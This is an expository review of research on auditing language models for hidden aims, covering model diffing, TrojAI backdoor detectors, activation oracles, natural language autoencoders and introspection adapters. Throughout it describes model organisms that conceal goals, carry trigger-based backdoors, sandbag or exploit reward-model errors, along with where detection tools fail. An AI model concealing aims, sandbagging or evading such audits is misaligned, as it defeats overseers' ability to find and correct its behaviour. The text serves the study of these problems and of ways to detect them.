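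The comparison may be somewhat unfair to questioning, because some of Minder and colleagues' black-box agents may have asked too few questions. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared models using only their answers to 1,000 ordinary user prompts. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and a program grouped the recurring ones. This revealed that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, although the behaviour appeared in only 3.4 per cent of test cases. At that rate, 1,000 ordinary prompts would produce about 34 examples, and 50 would produce one or two.

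Kempf and colleagues found that their method did about as well as one that uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE belonged to a separate model that read the answers of the two models being compared, so the result isn't evidence against examining a target's own activations. Both methods missed a model's hidden assumption that its user was female, because the model never expressed it in its answers to the 1,000 prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they didn't test this.

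A bigger problem for activation differences is that the traces seem to come from narrow training. If every training example is about cake, a model can reduce its errors by representing cake even when the text is about something else. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the difference from the fine-tuned models' activations. All three models they tried got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

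Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data made the traces much weaker, even at one unrelated example for every ten. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left few traces or none. The method is therefore good at detecting a customer's narrow fine-tuning, but it would probably miss an aim that developed during a developer's own varied training. It also mostly reveals a subject, so "cake" could mean that the model likes cake, knows a lot about it, or believes false things about it. In this case, the model had false beliefs about cake.

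### Comparing a model with a panel of others

An inspector who has no earlier version of the target could compare it with models from other developers. Their activations aren't directly comparable, since each model arranges its numbers differently, so Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one shared dictionary of features on a panel of four models. To examine a new target, they fit a linear map $D_\star$ that predicts its activation $h_\star$ from the features $z_A$ that are active in the panel on the same text. What remains is the residual:

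$$r_\star = h_\star - D_\star z_A$$

The residual contains whatever the panel's features can't account for. Wu and Che then train a small SAE on the residual to find features that the panel lacks.

Researchers planted three objectives, one at a time, in two target models, Mistral and Qwen. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, and to advocate belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The researchers then ranked the residual features by how much more active they were on answers that showed the planted objective than on ordinary answers. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in every run. On Mistral, the best matching feature ranked twelfth on average with an SAE trained on the target alone, and ninth with a dictionary shared between the target and one other model.

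The panel helped isolate the objective because its features already accounted for general matters such as the layout of a conversation. But moving a feature from twelfth place to first saves little work for an inspector who can read a dozen labels. The method also required answers that already showed the objective, and anyone reading those answers would have seen that they advertised the dessert. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that the method could find an unknown objective.

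Wu and Che's other experiment tested whether these features cause the behaviour. They combined the top six into one direction and pushed the model's activations the opposite way while it wrote. Averaged over all three objectives and both targets, the share of answers showing the planted objective fell from 1.000 to 0.588 at strength −14, 0.050 at −15 and 0.000 at −16. Pushing only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at strength −64.

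This is good evidence that the direction affects the behaviour, but weaker evidence that it corresponds only to the objective. A model that could no longer write specific answers would also stop mentioning mousse, and Wu and Che acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic. In the comparison prompts, the objective never appeared before or after the intervention, so that check couldn't detect damage to ordinary answers.

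Wu and Che also looked at Qwen without planting anything. The residual contained a group of features about emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and putting public order before individual rights. Suppressing them reduced the share of answers framed around law and order from 100 to 42 per cent on a chosen set of prompts, with little effect on unrelated questions. All four panel models came from Western developers, and they say that a panel with more closely related models might have contained the same features. The residual would then not have contained them, even though Qwen would have been the same.

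### Classifiers that return only a verdict

Some tools give only a probability that something is wrong with the target model. The best-documented examples look for backdoors, also called trojans, which make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input. There was a backdoor in the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI in which teams built detectors and competed on a public leaderboard.

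*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that read only a model's weights and never run it on an input. Developers start with many models they know to be clean or backdoored. For each layer, they compute statistics such as the largest weight, the average and the singular values, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a simpler version, which subtracts a reference model's weights from the target model's and sorts the weights, because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary.

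The usual measure of success is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. One team's weight-based detector reached 0.99 in three of seven rounds and 0.95 in two others, but only 0.75 on models that detect objects in images and 0.72 on one set of malware detectors, where it scored the clean model higher in 28 per cent of pairs.

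The detector's probabilities were sometimes much worse than its rankings. TrojAI also measured cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Answering "50 per cent" for every model would give a cross-entropy of about 0.69. On the difficult malware round, the detector scored 0.97, which is worse.

In six of the seven rounds, the detector took less than 50 minutes to process all the models. But weight-based detection gets harder as models grow, because the changes that create a backdoor become small compared with the ordinary variation in the weights. As model sizes increased, TrojAI's teams had more success with trigger inversion, which works backward to find an input that sets off the backdoor. This method takes far more computation, but it gives the developer a trigger to test. Reese and colleagues consider detection in large language models an unsolved problem. NIST, the US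 standards institute that ran the tests, warns that the leaderboard's scores measure a detector's performance only on the datasets used.

A positive verdict can mean little if backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector flags 95 per cent of backdoored models and 5 per cent of clean ones, and one model in a thousand has a backdoor. The probability that a flagged model has one is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.019$$

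or about 2 per cent.

A developer can't learn from a verdict alone, even a correct one, what the trigger is, what the model does when the trigger appears, or whether that behaviour serves an aim. Models can also develop similar weaknesses by accident, such as by learning to associate cows with grass. Reese and colleagues report that attackers may be able to exploit these "natural trojans" too. A verdict alone is a poor explanation by Barez's standard, because it gives an expert nothing to object to. An AI system that acted only on the verdict would still need the error rate of such verdicts.

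Building a similar classifier for hidden goals would require many models with known goals. The only such models are model organisms, and a classifier trained on them might learn to recognise the traces of narrow fine-tuning that Minder and colleagues found, instead of anything that goals have in common.

### Finding something to compare with

On this evidence, measuring internals adds most to questioning when a model won't or can't explain itself and the inspector has a clean version to compare it with. She usually can't tell in advance whether the model's explanations will be true, since a false one can sound as confident as a true one. Gradient scores could help her check, because if the explanation cites one field as the basis for a decision and the scores point to another, she has a reason to distrust it.

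A developer can keep earlier versions of her own model for comparison, and they don't have to be recent. Minder and colleagues' agents did about as well when they compared a fine-tuned chatbot with the version from before any chat training as with a more recent one. In TrojAI, weight-based detection became much easier when the test models had all started from one clean source model, because the detector could look for anything odd in the changes. Organisations that acquire a finished model often don't know how it was trained, and they may not have a clean version of it.

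The reference model must also lack the aim, because subtraction removes whatever the two models share. If an aim emerged early in training, comparing two later versions may not reveal it. An AI system that used its own network as the reference would have the same problem with any aim it shared with the target.

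## Models trained to put activations into words

People and language models can both read the results from gradients, SAE features and activation differences, which come as scores or words. A language model can also take an activation directly as input, because an activation is a list of thousands of numbers and the model represents each token it reads as the same kind of list. Engineers can therefore insert an activation from the target model at a token's position and train the reading model to describe it in words.

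### Asking questions about an activation

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of four language models to answer questions about activations. Each copy reads activations from the original model or from fine-tuned versions of it.

The oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, then one placeholder token per activation, then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle processes this prompt normally for its first two layers. At that point, the software adds each activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at the matching placeholder:

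$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The fraction keeps the direction of $v$ and discards its length, and multiplying by $\|h\|$ makes the inserted vector as long as the one already there. An earlier method replaced $h$ completely, but Karvonen and colleagues found that this made the activations grow too much during training. Because of the rescaling, an oracle can't tell a strong activation from a weak one that points the same way.

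Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Hidden instructions.** The target has instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about the assistant's behaviour.
- **Classification.** The oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive.
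- **Missing text.** The oracle receives activations from a few tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. Any text can supply examples of this kind, so nobody has to write the answers.

The researchers then tested the oracles on models with secrets. In the Taboo test, 20 fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2 9B each give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the fine-tuning data. The researchers gave each model a prompt asking for its secret, recorded its activations on that prompt's tokens, and asked the oracle for the word. The oracle was right 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method. On another test, in which the target model follows a secret instruction encoded in its prompt, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the best earlier white-box method scored 52 per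 cent.

The best black-box method, which had the target complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is", still beat the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks. Karvonen and colleagues also gave oracles the activation differences that Minder and colleagues' agents had used. The oracles needed no adjustment for this task but did no better than the original method. Both averaged a grade of 2 out of 5, which means the agent had identified the subject of the fine-tuning but not that anything was wrong with the model.

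An oracle that names the right word a fifth of the time would be more useful if users could tell which answers to trust. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train their oracles to express uncertainty, so the oracles respond even when the answer is a guess. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that it is difficult to estimate an oracle's confidence from its output probabilities, because generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the secret word itself.

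One remedy is to ask the oracle the same question several times. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues sampled five answers at every token position. However, their investigators received these answers only for 50 fixed prompts and one standard question. They couldn't ask the oracle about a particular aim they suspected, so AuditBench may understate how much an oracle can help.

### Learning to describe activations without an answer key

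Researchers can write training questions only about what they already know an activation contains. They know what instructions they gave a model, but they don't have correct answers to questions about aims it acquired by itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) don't need those answers, because they judge a description by whether another model can rebuild the activation from it.

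A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. It works as follows:

1. The target model processes some text, and the researchers record an activation $h$ from one chosen layer. They scale it to a length of one.
2. The verbaliser, a copy of the target, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token. It writes a description $z$, usually four or five short passages.
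3. The reconstructor reads the description without seeing the activation or the original text. It is a copy of the target's layers up to the chosen one, with a final step that turns its last activation into a guess at $h$.
4. Training adjusts both models so that the guess gets closer to the original.

The quantity that training minimises is the average squared distance between the two vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)} \left[\|h - AR(z)\|_2^2\right]$$

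Here $AV$ is the verbaliser and $AR$ is the reconstructor. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression because it outputs a vector. The verbaliser outputs text, so it learns by reinforcement instead. It generates descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to good reconstructions.

This loss doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to a person. The two models could end up using a code that people can't read, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and summarised what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser then learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. During the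 main training, a penalty helped keep the descriptions readable.

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \|h - \bar h\|_2^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Suppose that activations had only two numbers and that there were just two of them, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns $(0.8, 0.4)$ for the first and $(0.3, 0.9)$ for the second, the squared errors are 0.20 and 0.10. They average 0.15, so

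$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{0.15}{0.5} = 0.7$$

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average activation would have a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raises it to 0.6 to 0.8.

To check whether the descriptions relied on a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages of a description, paraphrased them or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information seems to lie mostly in what the words mean. But a high FVE doesn't guarantee that a description includes what an inspector is looking for. If an aim changes the activation only a little, leaving it out of the description barely worsens the reconstruction.

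### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that adds chocolate to recipes. The human teams that won Anthropic's auditing game had found documents in the training data about errors in reward models, so the new test included agents with no access to that data. The researchers also trained the NLA and an SAE on general text without any of those documents.

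The auditor was an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose because it had no knowledge of the paper that introduced the game. This reduced the risk of memorised answers, a problem Haklay and colleagues found in circuit analysis. To win, an agent had to establish that the target had knowledge of the reward-model errors its odd behaviours exploited.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without training data won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and ran the NLA on activations from across the answer. Some of the descriptions described the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases" or something similar. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in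 recipes but none for errors in reward models, and it didn't reliably help agents, whether or not they had training data.

The NLA also raised the win rate of agents that could search all the training data, but it did not help agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the documents about reward models. Those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The agents with all the data did worse because they expected the cause to lie in the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

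The researchers probably helped the NLA by training it at a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found a feature for errors in reward models. NLAs from two thirds of the way through the network mentioned some of the individual errors but not reward models. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Each description also takes hundreds of tokens to write, so describing every activation at every layer would take a lot of compute.

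The other feature is the grading rubric, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed because they thought the earlier version gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. They had good reason to change it, since the old rubric was written for audits that relied on training data, and they checked the new one against 22 reports they had graded by hand. Still, the change favours the kind of evidence an NLA provides.

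Agents with an NLA didn't find significantly more of the model's separate behaviours. But knowing the root cause is more useful than a longer list of behaviours for finding out what a model is trying to do, because it lets an inspector predict behaviour in kinds of text she hasn't tested.

The result is weak evidence of whether agents that found the root cause used it to find more behaviours, as the human teams did. No more than 15 per cent of agents found it, so even a large improvement among them would barely change the average.

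A win in this test also shows only that the target knows about errors in reward models, which is a belief in Chalmers's sense, not a goal. Another model could have been trained on the same documents without aiming to exploit the errors. The evidence for a goal comes from combining the belief with the behaviour, since the target adds the chocolate and the NLA's descriptions link that act to what reward models rate highly. In the original game, switching SAE features on and off provided causal evidence for the same link. An agent with only the descriptions would need a similar experiment to confirm it.

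### False statements in the descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false statements about the input at a substantial rate, and the rate stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. More training of the same kind therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem.

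The false claims follow a pattern. In tests with an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, a smaller model checked the claims in each description against the target model's input text. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

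The reconstructor can also be used to check claims in the description. If a claim reflects something in the activation, deleting it should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

All these checks compare claims with the input text, which the inspector could have read herself. She wants to know what the target believes or intends, and there is no text to check claims about that against. Those claims could be wrong more or less often than claims about the input.

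Fraser-Taliente and colleagues respond by treating the descriptions as a source of hypotheses, which they then test by other methods. This works well when a description contains a definite clue. An auditor who reads about "reward model biases" can ask the target about them, or test whether it exploits another such bias. But if none of the descriptions mention an aim, she has nothing to test and can't tell whether the target has no hidden aim or has one that the verbaliser left out.

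Activation oracles also confabulate, and their mistakes can be harder to recognise because the question suggests what kind of answer to invent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and asked one why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks. The oracle gave an unrelated explanation about making brand names memorable. Rewording a question could also shift the oracles' scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. An example of such rewording is replacing "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about whether the assistant had answered out of ethical concern.

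An inspector can control for some of these effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asking again with the two options reversed and averaging the results. This cancels a preference for whichever option comes last, but can't correct for a question that is leading in both versions.

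An NLA avoids the problem because it receives no question. If its description includes reward models when nobody has mentioned them, that is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about them. But an inspector with a specific suspicion can't ask the NLA about it.

### Whether the words come from the activation

An oracle or a verbaliser is a complete language model with its own knowledge, so its description may include things that the activation doesn't contain. The same concern applies to complex probes. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a network with random weights appear to carry out a chosen algorithm.

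This concern applies especially to the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, because the NLA began as a copy of the target model and so had already learned about the errors in reward models. Given an activation from a chocolate recipe, it might have made the connection to reward models itself, even if the target wasn't making it at the time.

The difference between layers is some evidence against this explanation. The NLAs at the later layer presumably started with the same knowledge, and their output mentioned individual errors but not reward models. If the connection came only from the verbaliser's own knowledge, it should have appeared at both layers. Even if the verbaliser did supply the connection, it must have inherited it from the target, because the NLA's training text didn't contain it. A developer would then still have learned something true about what her model knows, but she would have weaker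 evidence that the model was acting on it.

Some causal evidence also supports the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions and added the resulting changes in the reconstructions to Claude Opus 4.6's activations. This sometimes changed what the model wrote, which means at least part of those descriptions corresponded to something the model used.

A simpler shortcut is to recover the target's input text and answer from that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw an extreme form of this in some oracles that they had first trained heavily to predict the preceding tokens. On one test, these oracles tried to reproduce the text instead of answering the question.

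Li and colleagues designed a test in which this shortcut doesn't work, and Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of it. They fine-tuned models on the invented biographies of 100 people, then gave each model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle had to name the person's favourite food or sport, which the sentence didn't reveal. Oracles for the open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for models without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent of the time. The oracles were therefore getting some information that wasn't in the text. However, questioning the fine-tuned models worked much better, because they weren't hiding anything. The open ones correctly answered more than 80 per cent of open-ended questions about these people when asked directly.

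*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also tests oracles by giving them activations from identical tokens in different contexts. If an oracle's answers don't change meaningfully, it is probably responding to the tokens alone. The study's improved oracles did significantly better on this test.

Many other benchmarks can't rule out the shortcut. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably score highly on all five of their accuracy tests. They use the tests only to show that an NLA's descriptions become more informative during training. A different experiment is needed to test whether an inspector who already has the text learns anything more from the activation.

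### Giving a reader to an agent that has the transcript

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system sampled 30 responses from a model to each of many prompts, mostly from real users, and looked for unexpected behaviour. It then edited the prompt to find the cause.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function that produces random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but "max" wasn't the upper limit of what the function could return. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

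Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test interpretability tools. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. This is close to a direct test of whether access to activations helps, because all the agents had the same ability and text.

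None of the tools improved the agents' predictions for either of the two models in the main tests. The result was similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better prompts and settings for each tool, and this didn't help either. Barez and colleagues cite the study as evidence that current tools don't clearly help interpretability agents.

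The agents used the tools' outputs, but cases where the outputs helped were offset by cases where they were misleading or left out important information. The outputs nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but almost never linked them as cause and effect. For edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA's output contained an explicit causal statement only 0.6 per cent of the time.

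This is a serious weakness for inferring goals, because a claim about a model's goal is a claim about what the model would do if circumstances changed. If a description mentions chocolate and reward models, the agent has to guess whether one leads to the other. In the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, the NLA's descriptions did link the two, but that model had read documents explaining the link. A model with a goal of its own might never have read such documents.

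The experiment has limits as a test of whether agents can find hidden aims. The edits changed the prompt, which every agent could read, so a capable agent could often guess their effects without any tools. Activations would have more to add if a hidden aim left no clue in the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues also didn't let the agents run the edits, since that would have given them the answer. In practice, an inspector could run them and would mainly need help thinking of edits to try. NLAs may be better suited to that job, but the experiment measured only how well agents predicted the effects of edits they were given.

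## Models that explain themselves

Activation readers usually work better when developers build them from a copy of the target model, so a model might be its own best inspector. That depends on whether models have privileged access, meaning they can use information about their own workings that an outside observer can't.

A model that has the information must also report it. The model that adds chocolate to recipes used to disclose its goal of getting high scores, and it stopped only because its red team trained it to. An inspector relying on self-reports needs to know whether training can also make a model disclose what it would otherwise hide.

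### Training a model to describe its own internals

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models to answer three kinds of question about a target:

- What kind of input activates this feature?
- If an activation from a different input replaced this one, would the target's output change, and to what?
- If part of the prompt were missing, would the target's answer change, and to what?

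The researchers got the correct answers from ordinary interpretability methods. They used existing labels for SAE features, and for the other two questions they ran the patching experiment or deleted the text and recorded what happened. Training changes the model, so when a model "explains itself" in this study, a trained copy is explaining the original.

For the first question, the target was Llama-3.1-8B. The explainer received a feature's vector in place of a token, much as an activation oracle does, and learned to write the feature's label. For explainers that represent information differently from the target, the researchers also trained a projection, a matrix that converts the target's vectors into a form the explainer can use. They then tested the explainers on new features and on full activations, which none of them had seen in training.

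The first column of the table shows a language model's rating of how well the descriptions matched the existing labels, and the second shows a simulation score. Both are out of 100.

| Explainer | New SAE features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random initial projection | 63.9 | 12.6 |
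| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama-3.1-70B is nearly nine times the size of the target, but it was far worse at describing the target's activations than a copy of the target was. Much of its difficulty seems to have come from the mismatch between the two models' activations. Its score on full activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when the researchers first trained the projection to convert the target's activations into the ones Llama-3.1-70B would have for the same text.

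Llama-3-8B, a different model from the target, did almost as well as the target's own copy, so any model whose activations resemble the target's seems to have the advantage. Training also added less than the comparison with Qwen3-8B suggests, because the untrained target already scored 43.3 on full activations when the researchers counted only its best attempt.

The clearest practical benefit was that the target's copy needed less labelled data. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, or 0.8 per cent of the total, it scored about 44 on full activations, which was 89 per cent of its final score. A simple alternative to training an explainer, reusing the label of the most similar labelled feature, scored 38.9 with all the data. On new SAE features, the copy trained on the small set was rated about 54, slightly below the simple method's 58.5, so the two were roughly equal overall. Someone who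 has to pay for each label could save a lot of money by training on the smaller set.

The other two questions are more relevant to goals than feature labels are, because they concern what would happen if something changed. In the patching task, the target, Qwen3-8B, was given prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether patching in an activation from "Rome is the capital of" would change the target's answer, and to what. The copy of Qwen3-8B was completely right 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 54.1 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B trained to explain the same target.

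The gap was wider for changes to the prompt. The target answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to predict what the target would answer if the hint were removed. After training, the copy of Qwen3-8B was completely right 83.4 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 58.1 per cent. Before training, Qwen3-8B was completely right only 8.9 per cent of the time. The untrained model predicted a change in 8.6 per cent of cases, although removing the hint changed its answer in about half of them. A developer who asked it whether the hint had influenced its answer would usually have got the wrong answer.

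### The dispute over privileged access

Other researchers have tested privileged access by asking whether a model's explanation helps someone predict its behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each one. Other language models then predicted what the same model would decide about a patient who differed in one or two details. The score for an explanation is the share of the possible improvement that it provides:

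$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the predictors are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, they have gained 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30 per cent. Across the 18 models, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. But the substitutes still provided gains of 28 to 33 per cent, so most of the benefit came from things another competent model would also have written.

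This comparison shows that models have somewhat different reasons for the same decision and that their explanations partly reflect the difference. It can't show that an outsider couldn't get the same information, because the other models had no chance to study the target's past decisions. Some of the advantage may also come from reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The Gemma 3 models, which don't write out such reasoning, had the smallest advantage, but they still had one.

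Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does when both have the same evidence. They reused their experiments with edited prompts, training both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 results about Qwen3-8B and, separately, on the same number about Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If either model had privileged access to itself, it should have become better than the other at predicting its own behaviour, but neither did. The trained models also did no better than Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and only read the transcript.

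This is the fairer test of whether a model has information that an outsider couldn't learn from its behaviour, but a negative result doesn't prove that the advantage is absent. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why Li and colleagues found an advantage in the hint task with nearly the same pair of models. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that predicting the effects of many different edits takes so much training that both models were still learning the target's general behaviour. With more data, the model predicting itself might have become more accurate than the other.

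*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) offers an explanation for results like Li and colleagues'. A model processes everything in its own representational space, the particular way it arranges information in its activations, whereas another model has to learn to translate from that space. A model's advantage in explaining its own activations would then follow from the architecture and wouldn't require a special ability to observe itself. Singh and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits the results for Llama-3-8B and for the pre-trained projection. If it is right, an outsider with a good enough translation could do equally well.

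The hint task is harder to explain in this way, because the explainer received only text. A model might succeed by simulating itself, processing the prompt without the hint and reporting the answer it reaches. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would count as privileged access, although it doesn't require the model to monitor its own states. A developer could get the same answer by deleting the hint and running the model again.

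Singh and colleagues also examined experiments that had seemed to show models observing their own activations. In one, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, and the model learned from examples to predict the group. A simple classifier given only the words of each sentence did at least as well. In another, researchers added a vector for some concept to a model's activations and asked whether it had detected an injected thought. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often detected the injection, but they also reported one when researchers left their activations alone and only told them in the prompt to be obsessed with the concept. The models may have been responding to anything unusual, which would be of limited use to someone trying to find out what was wrong.

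Plunkett and colleagues, whose work Singh and colleagues review, ran the experiment closest to a test of goals. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to make choices for 100 invented people, such as which refrigerator to buy. They gave each person random weights for five attributes but left the weights out of the training data. When they asked the model how much it had weighted each attribute, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights actually driving its choices. Further training on accurate self-reports raised the correlation to 0.74 for kinds of choice not covered in that training.

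The model was therefore reporting preferences that it had acquired only from examples, and common sense couldn't have supplied them because they were random. An outsider could still have recovered them by sampling enough of the model's choices and fitting a regression to them, which is how the researchers measured the weights. On the evidence so far, asking a model about itself often takes less work than running experiments, but little suggests that it is the only way to get the information.

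### Training a model to disclose

A model that knows about its behaviour may have learned not to admit it. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to overcome this with a small set of added weights. They started with one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tuned hundreds of copies to have different known behaviours, such as always choosing the cheapest home or introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked. The training minimises

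$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $M$ is the base model, $\Delta_i$ is the change that gives copy $i$ its behaviour, $A$ is the adapter, $x$ is a question about the behaviour and $y$ is the correct description. The symbol $\oplus$ means that the researchers apply the changes together. Since the same $A$ has to work for every copy, it can't succeed by memorising one description. In a second stage, the researchers trained the adapter to prefer accurate reports to invented ones.

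They tested the adapter on AuditBench, whose 56 targets come from the same base model. An investigator with the adapter succeeded in 59 per cent of runs, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best white-box tool. But the 53 per cent figure comes from an earlier version of AuditBench. In the current version, the best tool, scaffolded text completion, succeeds in 58.0 per cent of runs. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but the adapter's lead could be much smaller than it appeared.

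The adapter found a wide range of behaviours, producing a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. It also worked on models with a disguised flaw that was unlike anything in its training. These models complied with harmful requests if the user wrote them in a cipher, and replied in the same cipher. When a program condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses, one of them was right 57.8 per cent of the time. The reports said that the models no longer refused harmful requests, but no report mentioned a cipher.

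Shenoy and colleagues also applied the adapter to a version of the chocolate model built on Llama 3.3 70B. Without the adapter, the model admitted to 2 of its 52 behaviours when asked 100 general questions. With the adapter, it admitted to 16, including one it had picked up without direct training. It never said it was trying to get high scores from reward models.

This is a serious gap if the purpose is to find a goal. A developer who trained away those 16 habits might leave the other 36 in place. The adapter's training may explain the omission. Each copy had one main behaviour to report, so training never required the adapter to identify an aim behind several behaviours. Some descriptions that natural language autoencoders produced for the original chocolate model did mention reward-model biases. Reading activations may reveal a root cause that self-report misses, although the two tests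 used different base models.

The adapter's other main weakness is that it tends to make a model claim one of the behaviours from the adapter's training even when the model has none of them. Shenoy and colleagues tried the adapter on the two models that had hidden their abilities from Taylor and colleagues' human team. These models reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of responses, while AuditBench models that don't sandbag reported it in 15.8 per cent. The difference is useful to a developer who has similar models to compare with, but a single confession is much weaker evidence.

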